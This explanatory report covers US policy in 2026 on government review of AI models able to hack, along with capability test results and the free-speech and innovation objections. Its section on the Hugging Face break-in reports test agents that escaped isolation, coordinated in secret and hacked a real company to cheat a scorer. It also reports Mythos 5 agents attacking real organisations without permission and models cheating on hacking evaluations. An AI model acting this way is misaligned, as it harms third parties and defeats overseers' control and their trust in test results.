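# Government review of AI models with hacking ability, and the free-speech and innovation objections

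## What are cyber-capable AI models, and why is their release disputed?

A cyber-capable AI model is an AI system that can find flaws in software, write working attacks that exploit them or break into computer systems, well enough to matter for security. Such models became an issue in American policy in the spring of 2026, after the AI company Anthropic built one and chose not to offer it to the general public. By the end of June, President Trump had ordered a programme for examining the strongest models before release. His Commerce Department had also forced Anthropic to switch off two models it had already launched, and his officials had asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to hold back its newest model. Much of the dispute is about what officials may do with what they learn from examining a model, especially whether a company must wait for their consent before releasing it.

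### Models, weights and release

Cyber-capable AI models take in text, including computer code, and produce more of it. When a developer connects one to other software, it can also run commands, read the results and try again, which makes hacking possible. Developers train these models rather than writing their behaviour line by line. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good enough. The weights are, for practical purposes, the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run it.

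Anthropic, in *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the hacking skill of its Claude Mythos Preview to general strength in coding and reasoning, so a developer could not simply leave hacking out as if it were a separate component. The models at issue are therefore what the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls frontier models, "highly capable general-purpose AI models", and a government that examines their hacking ability is examining products that people use for everything else. Hundreds of millions of people used Fable 5, one of the two models that Commerce restricted in June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

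Developers can release a model as closed or open-weight. With a closed model, customers send requests to servers that the developer controls or authorises. The developer can refuse some requests, watch for misuse, ban a user or withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the model file. Anyone can then download it, run it privately and retrain it to drop its refusals, and no later order can call back the copies. A mistaken release is therefore partly reversible for a closed model but close to permanent for an open one. Yet the government's new framework reportedly covers only closed models (Campus Technology, *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*).

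### One skill, two uses

A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner never intended. An exploit is the code or input that takes advantage of the mistake. For example, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system common in firewalls. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it. OpenBSD's developers had not known about the flaw, which made it a zero-day, so named because developers have had zero days to fix it. Developers fix a vulnerability by releasing a patch, a corrected version of the program, which protects only the machines whose owners install it. Serious attacks often chain several vulnerabilities, using one to get in as an ordinary user and another to take over the machine.

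A defender reads the code, suspects a flaw, writes an exploit to prove the flaw is real, and then writes the patch. An attacker follows the same steps up to the exploit, then uses it. Because most of the work is the same, a model that is good at one job will be good at much of the other. Hacking ability is therefore called "dual-use", a term that export regulators apply to goods with both civilian and military applications, such as lasers.

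Developers try to separate defensive from offensive uses with safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests and use other programs to screen its output. But OpenAI, in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), warned customers that its safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, because defence and offence "can initially look similar". Safeguards can also be bypassed with a jailbreak, which gets a model to do what they should make it refuse. Anthropic doubts that any company can rule out jailbreaks at present. The June order against its models seems to have been based on one, and by Anthropic's account the bypass amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Software maintainers routinely make such requests, but an official worried about foreign military hackers could see the same request as a way to get a list of targets. Anthropic has the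 most to gain from making the bypass sound trivial, though it also complained that the government's letter gave no specifics.

A model may not be equally good at attack and defence. OpenAI judged its GPT-5.6 Sol better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at reliably carrying out an attack from start to finish. The argument for giving defenders a new model first is that they need time to find flaws, fix them and get the fixes onto everyone's machines, whereas an attacker needs only one unpatched flaw. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to roughly 50 organisations in April. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced about 150 more participants. This approach requires someone to choose the early recipients, known in the policy debate as trusted partners, while everyone else waits for access.

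### Test, delay, permit, punish

A government worried about these models can do four quite different things, and commentators often run them together under the word "regulation".

The government can test a model before outside users get access to it. Officials measure what the model can do, but the developer may release it regardless of the results. In May, the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI already had similar arrangements. This report uses "pre-release review" for any government examination of a model before outside users get it, whether or not officials can block the release.

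The government can ask a company to delay a release. In June, OpenAI began GPT-5.6 with a small group of partners because the administration asked it to, though no legal order required it. A company can in principle decline, but the government also awards contracts, funds research and controls exports, and Campus Technology listed all three as sources of leverage. Lawyers call this kind of pressure informal coercion, or jawboning, when the request is backed by a threat.

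The government can require a licence, which means the developer may not release the model until the government agrees. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), expressly declines to authorise a mandatory system of this kind. Ten days after he signed it, Commerce used its older export powers to bar every foreign national from Anthropic's two models, and Anthropic shut them off for everybody to comply. A congressional letter of June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) described this as a licence requirement on "public distribution" of a model. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, went further and said the country had an "informal" licensing regime, according to *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026).

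Finally, the government can leave the release of models unregulated and punish misuse afterwards. The same executive order tells the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under existing hacking and fraud laws. This approach burdens only wrongdoers, but it comes after the damage is done, and American prosecutors can rarely bring a hacker who works for a foreign army to court.

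If officials do nothing, a developer can still release a model under voluntary testing, but not under licensing, which requires a permit first.

### The agencies

Several federal bodies have a hand in this:

- The Department of Commerce administers the export controls that it used against Anthropic, and also houses the government's civilian model testers.
- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is that testing unit, within Commerce.
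- The National Security Agency (NSA), the military's electronic-intelligence agency, decides which models are "covered frontier models", the order's term for those whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and helps bodies such as rural hospitals and local utilities defend theirs.
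- The National Cyber Director coordinates cyber policy from the White House, and his office called in technology companies in late April to discuss Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

How agencies should divide the work is also disputed, because a civilian standards office can publish its findings more readily than an intelligence agency can. Administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. In August, the NSA's deputy director said his agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

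### Security, expression and innovation

The security case for review is that a few weeks of examination is a small delay compared with the harm a cyber-capable model could do. Banks, hospitals and power grids have always run on flawed software, protected partly because few people had the skill to find and exploit the flaws. A cyber-capable model gives that skill to paying customers. Its developer has a commercial reason to launch early, will not pay for the damage if a hospital loses its records, and does not know what the intelligence agencies know about foreign hackers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reason for the June order was the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere would get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Models can also do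 harm without a malicious user. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its own models had hacked into another company, Hugging Face, as Forlini (2026) noted in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

Defenders of free expression object to the government having this power at all. People use these models to write, learn and argue, and publishing software is one way of telling others how something works. A rule that requires an official's approval before publication is a prior restraint, the form of control that American courts have distrusted most. A secret standard makes it worse, because an official can hold up a company for its politics, or for what its model tells people, and claim the reason is security. Roytburg and Nolan reported critics' warnings that a system without published criteria or an appeal invites this discrimination. Only months before the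 June order, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and effectively blacklisted it, as Axios recounted in *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. That sequence does not prove retaliation, but without a public standard, outsiders have little to check the government's explanation against.

The innovation objection is that delaying a model's release holds back its benefits as well as its risks. OpenAI complained that government-controlled access "keeps the best tools" from cyber defenders as well as from ordinary users. Anthropic argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could launch anything. Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on August 3 that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and governments towards Chinese ones. A classified review also requires staff and secure facilities,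 which large companies can afford more easily than small ones.

### Who is on which side

Views on reviewing AI models don't follow party lines. On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, which had asked developers to run safety evaluations, but about fifteen months later his own White House was preparing to vet models. His opponents have not rejected government review outright. The five senators asked for a public framework with a way to appeal. The Center for American Progress attacks the administration's "de facto AI model licensing system", but wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to court review. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have drafted a bill with requirements for frontier models, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with state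 laws. A coalition of groups from left and right wants the White House to publish its framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

The companies disagree as well. Anthropic, which suffered most from government action, still says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress sets up a fair and transparent process. OpenAI went along with the delay but does not want such a process to become the "long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, nonetheless called the government's technical abilities "impressive" once the model was out, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Meta had still not signed a testing agreement in late June, when the White House was pressing it to do so, as Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*. Developers of open models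 also have a grievance, because the White House largely left them out when it previewed the framework to the big companies, as Stan found.

### Timeline for 2026

- April 7: Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and limits it to selected partners.
- June 2: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which sets up voluntary pre-release review.
- June 12: Commerce bars foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disables both for all customers.
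- June 26: OpenAI limits GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request.
- June 30: Commerce lifts its controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day, as Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.
- July 9: OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public.
- August 4: White House staff take companies through the finished review framework, with no plan to publish it, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).
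- October 13: The framework is still unpublished, as Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions*.

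## How large was the jump in AI hacking ability?

AI models were getting better at hacking for years before Mythos Preview. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that in 2023 the best models could manage only apprentice-level hacking tasks, which call for less than a year's experience. By 2025 some could do tasks that typically require more than ten years' experience. Given this trend, a new model is a step change only if it is well ahead of where the trend would have put it, not merely better than its predecessors. Mythos Preview meets that standard for writing exploits, where the best public estimate puts it about seven months ahead. It may have been a much smaller advance at finding flaws, the ability that Anthropic's biggest numbers measure.

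### What Mythos Preview found

The organisations that received the model in April were part of a programme called Project Glasswing. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, according to Quartz (2026). R&D World (2026) reported that OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.5-Cyber model to approved security partners that spring.

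Anthropic reported that after a month, most Glasswing partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. These were the companies' own counts, and Anthropic, which had a product to sell, chose them as examples. Partners had also signed confidentiality agreements, which Anthropic relaxed only in May, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

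The open-source results are better evidence, because outsiders checked some of them. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview over more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. The model reported 23,019 flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Six independent security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, then examined 1,752 of those 6,202 reports. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) described real flaws, but rated only 1,094 (62.4%) high or critical. The model had therefore overstated the severity of a real flaw in more than a quarter of the reports. If the rest are like the sample, the model had found nearly 3,900 high or critical flaws in code that much of the internet depends on.

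Repairs went much more slowly. By May 22, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. A serious bug took two weeks to patch on average. Anthropic expected many more patches soon because most of its reports were recent, but some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they could not keep up.

### The model or the money

It is unclear whether Mythos Preview found so many vulnerabilities because it was better at searching or because Anthropic paid for an enormous search. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined this question in June. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. The timing fits a sudden rise in spending as well as it fits a sudden jump in ability,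 and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget.

Results from curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, support the sceptics. Its maintainers had already checked the code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was more advanced than the earlier tools. One heavily audited project can't settle the question, since there may have been almost nothing left to find. Still, if older tools had already found nearly all the flaws, they must have been good. A security startup, AISLE, claimed that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one.

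Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was perhaps as good as an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that its predecessors were already very good. Its clearer advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. These improvements save a lot of human checking, which is now the bottleneck.

### Why a working intrusion is harder

A search for flaws can succeed even if many guesses are wrong, because someone can have thousands of copies of a model read different parts of a program and keep only the guess that turns out to be right. An exploit, however, has to be exactly right. To break into a company's network, a model has to complete many steps in the right order on several machines, keep track of what it has learned, and recover when a step fails.

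A steady improvement in each skill can produce a sudden leap in completed attacks. Suppose an attack has 32 steps that must be completed in order, each step succeeds independently of the others, and the attacker can't retry. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will finish the whole attack about 3% of the time. At 98% per step, it will finish about 52% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, because real models can retry, but they show that a model can be the first to finish an attack without being far above the trend.

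Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well models build exploits, into one index and plotted models by date. In April, Mythos Preview scored roughly what the trend since early 2025 would have reached in November, which put it about seven months ahead, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Mythos Preview's jump is large for a field where companies release new models every couple of months, though it amounts to months rather than years.

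The jump to the next model in the family, Claude Mythos 5, was much smaller. Anthropic released it in June. In a test by the security firm Irregular, it completed 36.7% of the end-to-end attack tasks, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Government tests

AISI tested Mythos Preview in two ways. The first was capture-the-flag, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The second was a cyber range, a simulated network that the model has to take over from end to end. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack starts with the intruder already inside the network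 and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and took over the whole network in 3 of its 10 attempts, the first model to do so. GPT-5.5 then also succeeded in 3 of 10. AISI had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, though some observers took the tie as evidence that Anthropic had exaggerated. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the version Glasswing partners received solved the range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also solved a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, where every earlier model had failed. With only ten attempts, the difference between three successes and six on the first range could be luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for the Cooling Tower result.

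Other companies caught up within about three months. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's testing unit CAISI, compared a new Chinese model with the American leaders. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed models had solved "The Last Ones" by then, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps on it. They also did well on ExploitBench, a test that Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. On average, they turned 20 of the flaws into the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code.

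These scores overstate the danger in some respects. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got the same help. The ranges have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and their designers built in a path to the goal. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it is inside, and that nobody yet knew how it would do against well-defended ones. In July, AISI also reported that models had cheated in all its hacking evaluations, so some successes may owe more to shortcuts than to skill.

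### How fast the trend was moving

The jump looks smaller when compared with the trend, because AI hacking ability was already rising steeply. AISI measures this trend by estimating how long each hacking task takes a human expert, then working out the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. This length is the model's "time horizon". For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, it was 16 minutes.

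In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, which means the length of task grows nearly 6-fold in a year instead of about 2.8-fold. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, has results for software tasks in general that imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend by a wide margin. AISI could not measure the margin because it had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were a one-off break or the start of a faster trend. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it later counted them among the "largest jumps" it had seen since testing began.

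The measured trend also depends on how much computing the testers pay for. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and AISI had stopped each attempt at 2.5 million tokens so that it could compare old models with new. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million lengthened the horizon of the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the past year's trend about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of a long attempt. No model completed "The Last Ones" on fewer than 30 million tokens. An official who tests a model with a low token limit may therefore approve one that could do much more for an attacker who lets it run longer. The attacker wouldn't need much money, since a 100-million-token run on that range cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6.

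Before Mythos Preview, Irregular had already seen success on its hardest tasks rise from almost nothing to roughly 60%, according to an AISI study of how test budgets affect scores. Progress was therefore already speeding up when two models exceeded the trend in April 2026.

### What practitioners saw

If attackers had gained as much as the test scores suggest, security companies should have noticed. Many of these companies share information about attacks through the Cyber Threat Alliance. In July, its leader, Michael Daniel, said members saw people using AI to do things "faster and at a slightly bigger scale". They had not seen the flood of attacks that analysts had warned about, according to CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?*. Some customers were also unimpressed with the tools. Eran Kinsbruner of the software-security firm Checkmarx set GPT-5.5 to scan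 a medium-sized collection of code. After 26 minutes he had almost used up his allowance and had only a general outline of the threats.

The absence of a flood of attacks is weak evidence about Mythos Preview, since criminals had no authorised way to use it. It is better evidence about GPT-5.5, which had matched the early Mythos Preview in AISI's test range and had been on public sale since April without causing a catastrophe. GPT-5.5's safeguards may have helped, and so may the people who watch real networks, who were absent from AISI's. But companies can take months to discover an intrusion, so three months without a catastrophe are only modest reassurance.

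At the same time, Will Loucks of the White House Office of the National Cyber Director said intruders were getting through every stage of an attack more quickly. He argued that speed and volume can be threatening even when attacks aren't cleverer, because defenders have less time to work out which alarms are real. His account and Daniel's are compatible, and together they describe AI as having made familiar attacks quicker but not yet overwhelming. In August, an industry letter predicted that AI would soon carry out more attacks and more complicated ones, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The forecast was partly prompted by an attack that no human attacker had ordered.

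### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several models could write exploits. It ran many copies of each as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, and intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

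OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided the work and took over where others had stopped. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and the agents' goal was to cheat the automatic scorer. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assignment and joined in anyway.

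The break-in provides evidence that the government tests did not, because Hugging Face was a real company with real defences and nobody had deliberately left a way through them. The agents found and used flaws that its staff did not know about, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained the highest level of access on one of its servers. OpenAI discovered its own part in the intrusion only on July 20, more than a week after it began. But the agents had some advantages that most criminals lack. There were hundreds of them, and OpenAI said that those driving the attack had used an extraordinary amount of reasoning effort. They also started with working credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet.

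The inquiry also had limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on "often-unreliable" AI agents to read the records, and gave OpenAI the right to remove non-public information. They said they had noted any removals that were important to their conclusions. OpenAI also treated the incident as serious, calling it a "warning shot" in its own account.

AISI disclosed a similar incident. During a routine hacking evaluation, agents running on Mythos 5 took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The model attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. These incidents are awkward for a policy of reviewing models before release, because the OpenAI model was never meant for release and the damage came from the testing itself.

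### Weaknesses in cryptography

By the summer, models were also finding weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it. In July, Anthropic's researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. They published both results. Neither affected any system then in use, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

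More serious findings followed. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the American government, which mentioned them in its own announcement on December 2. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected cryptographic methods, and they are withholding their techniques and the exact dates of discovery.

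Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the work the models did, how practical an attack would be, or how these models fit into any trend. But two rival companies made such discoveries independently within months, which makes luck a less likely explanation and suggests that others could do the same. The companies also warned that laboratories outside the United States are doing this research.

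These weaknesses are also harder to repair than the flaws Glasswing partners found. A patch corrects one program, but a weakness in the mathematics affects every program that uses the method, so the owners have to replace the method. They can replace it with post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses do not affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected to spend several years moving their own systems to those standards, but they now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

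## What does the American review of new models require?

The American review is legally voluntary, and Executive Order 14409 sets no penalty for a company that declines to show the government a new model. If a company takes part, federal agencies can examine the model for up to 30 days, and officials then help choose which outside organisations get it next. The detailed rules are in a framework that the White House finished by August 1 and has refused to publish, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from people who attended a briefing.

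### The testing agreements

The system grew out of agreements that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, had been making with developers for almost two years. CAISI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. It announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. These agreements gave the government access to each company's major new models before and after public release.

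On May 5, 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can measure abilities that the safeguards would otherwise block. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

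The announcement described testing, feedback and voluntary improvements, but no power to stop a release. The earlier agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results or include every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

In May, Commerce presented CAISI as the industry's main government contact for testing. Four weeks later, the executive order gave the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and CISA, and a consulting role to Commerce. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials behind the pause in CAISI's public reports, though CAISI was expected to keep testing models.

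### The cancelled signing

In early May, White House officials were still arguing about what an order should do. One plan would have made the Pentagon test models before federal, state and local governments used them. Axios reported that economic and technology advisers worried about complicating the use of AI, while security officials worried about a major AI-enabled attack.

The White House had a text of the order by May 20 and invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign it the next afternoon. It canceled the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger the American lead over China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, recount that one official blamed David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser,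 for derailing the order with a phone call. Sacks had reportedly passed on industry fears that voluntary review would turn into licensing.

Other accounts differ on the details. SiliconANGLE (2026) cited a Politico report that Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had also opposed the order, and that OpenAI had supported it. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* says Politico also reported a more practical explanation, that the top chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

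The leaked draft, which Gizmodo printed in full, gave agencies up to 90 days with a model, but participation was voluntary and the draft already contained the sentence disclaiming any licensing requirement. Frazier and Rozenshtein considered it about as mild as a serious government response could be. They argued that cancelling it would not keep the government out of AI, because officials would still get access to models through private arrangements, on terms that could vary from case to case.

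Trump was also under pressure from supporters who wanted more regulation, with Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies urging him to make testing mandatory. Senior aides then persuaded him that the administration could not put off a framework forever, and he approved a revised order on the night of June 1, according to the University of Georgia's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order*, a reposted news report. He signed it the next day. The important change was from 90 days to 30. The rest of the section on model review was almost word for word the text he had declined to sign.

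### Section 3, clause by clause

Most of the order is about the government's own cyber defences. Section 3, which is little more than a page long in the Federal Register, covers model review. The section gave the Treasury, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) and Homeland Security 60 days to set up the review system. The NSA acts for the Department of War, and CISA acts for Homeland Security.

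Clause (a) requires the agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. That phrase could mean either setting the threshold or deciding whether a particular model has passed it. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation*, a collection of comments from a think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Rosen and O'Brien interpret it to mean that the director decides which models are covered.

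Officials share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The order has no appeal procedure, and under section 5 it creates no rights enforceable in court. A company could therefore learn that its model is covered without seeing the test or having any way under the order to contest the result. Because the designation carries no legal duty under section 3, this defect is much less serious than it would otherwise be.

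Under clause (b)(i), a developer can ask the government whether a model "under development" is covered. The clause does not let an agency demand a model that a company has not offered.

Under clause (b)(ii), the developer can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The framework must include rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and nondisclosure, because someone could steal a copy held by the government. The Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also expected participating companies to face more probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

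Under clause (b)(iii), the developer and the government "collaborate" to choose the trusted partners that get early access. The stated aims are to promote secure innovation and strengthen critical infrastructure, and elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users. The clause does not specify what happens if the two sides disagree about a partner. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the order overall but warned that officials who help choose the recipients can favour some organisations and leave others less prepared for new attacks.

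Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing a model. An official therefore can't cite section 3 as the legal basis for blocking a model, but can still use any other power Congress has granted, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. Commerce relied on one of them, export control, when it acted against Anthropic ten days later.

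The order also leaves a lot out. The Institute's experts noted that outside evaluators have no apparent role in the benchmarking, and that a test of hacking ability would miss a model that was dangerous because it could help someone make a biological weapon. They wanted the framework to set out how a company should respond to alarming findings before passing a model on. One of them, Theo Bearman, doubted that short reviews would be enough, because outside evaluators working with AI companies had struggled to reach firm conclusions in the time allowed. AISI's finding that models hack better when they can run for longer supports his concern.

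### When the 30 days run

The order counts the government's 30 days with a model back from the day the developer plans to release it to "other trusted partners". The word "other" implies that the government is a trusted partner too, and the first to get the model. The Congressional Research Service and the Institute's experts both read the clause this way. News reports often say instead that the government gets the 30 days before the model's public release. On the day of the signing, Fortune described a system for vetting models "for up to a month before their public release", and Forlini repeated the mistake in August.

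A release under the order therefore has up to three stages. The government gets the model first, for up to 30 days, though a company can offer less time. Selected partners then use it for a period that the order does not limit. The public gets it last, if at all, and that could easily be more than 30 days after the government first gets access.

Mythos Preview shows why it matters which release the government's 30 days are counted back from. The model went to selected partners on April 7 but not to the general public. If the order had been in force and had counted back from public release, there would have been no date to count from, and the 30 days might never have begun. The actual wording counts back from the release to partners, so officials could have had the model from March 8, in time to help choose the partners.

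The framework may have changed this timing. Axios' *Scoop* refers only to a 30-day "pre-release" review, but it reports that officials encouraged companies to share models as close to public release as possible. If developers follow that advice, the partner stage could become very short. Whether the timing has changed depends on the text of the framework, which nobody outside the process can check.

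### What is known of the August framework

On August 3, a White House official announced that the framework had been finished by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had already commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. The next day, White House staff reviewed the framework with a larger group. Forlini's sources said Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended, along with some smaller companies. An article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, also lists Google among the companies allowed to know the details.

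People briefed on those meetings told Axios that a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national-security risks. The framework apparently doesn't clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk." If the account is right, the category has changed since the June order, which was concerned with hacking, because "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons or other dangers. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that open models are exempt.

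During the review, the models would be kept in high-security environments. The framework would limit which employees could use them and require detailed logs of who did. Axios did not specify whose employees, but the order addresses insider risk, which suggests that the limits apply at least to government employees. Officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. This would bring in more expertise, but more people would need access, and a company could find it harder to learn who is delaying its model.

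Testers learn more from the version that customers will use, and they don't waste time on prototypes. But the preference for nearly finished models also has a drawback, because companies generally use their strongest models internally long before releasing them, and they never release some of them. Joe O'Brien, one of the Institute's experts, had urged the NSA to include models meant only for internal use. The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened his case, because an internal OpenAI model was mainly responsible for it.

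### The argument over secrecy

The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which many people in Washington had expected to read. The White House offered little explanation for withholding the framework. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to ..." the official told Axios.

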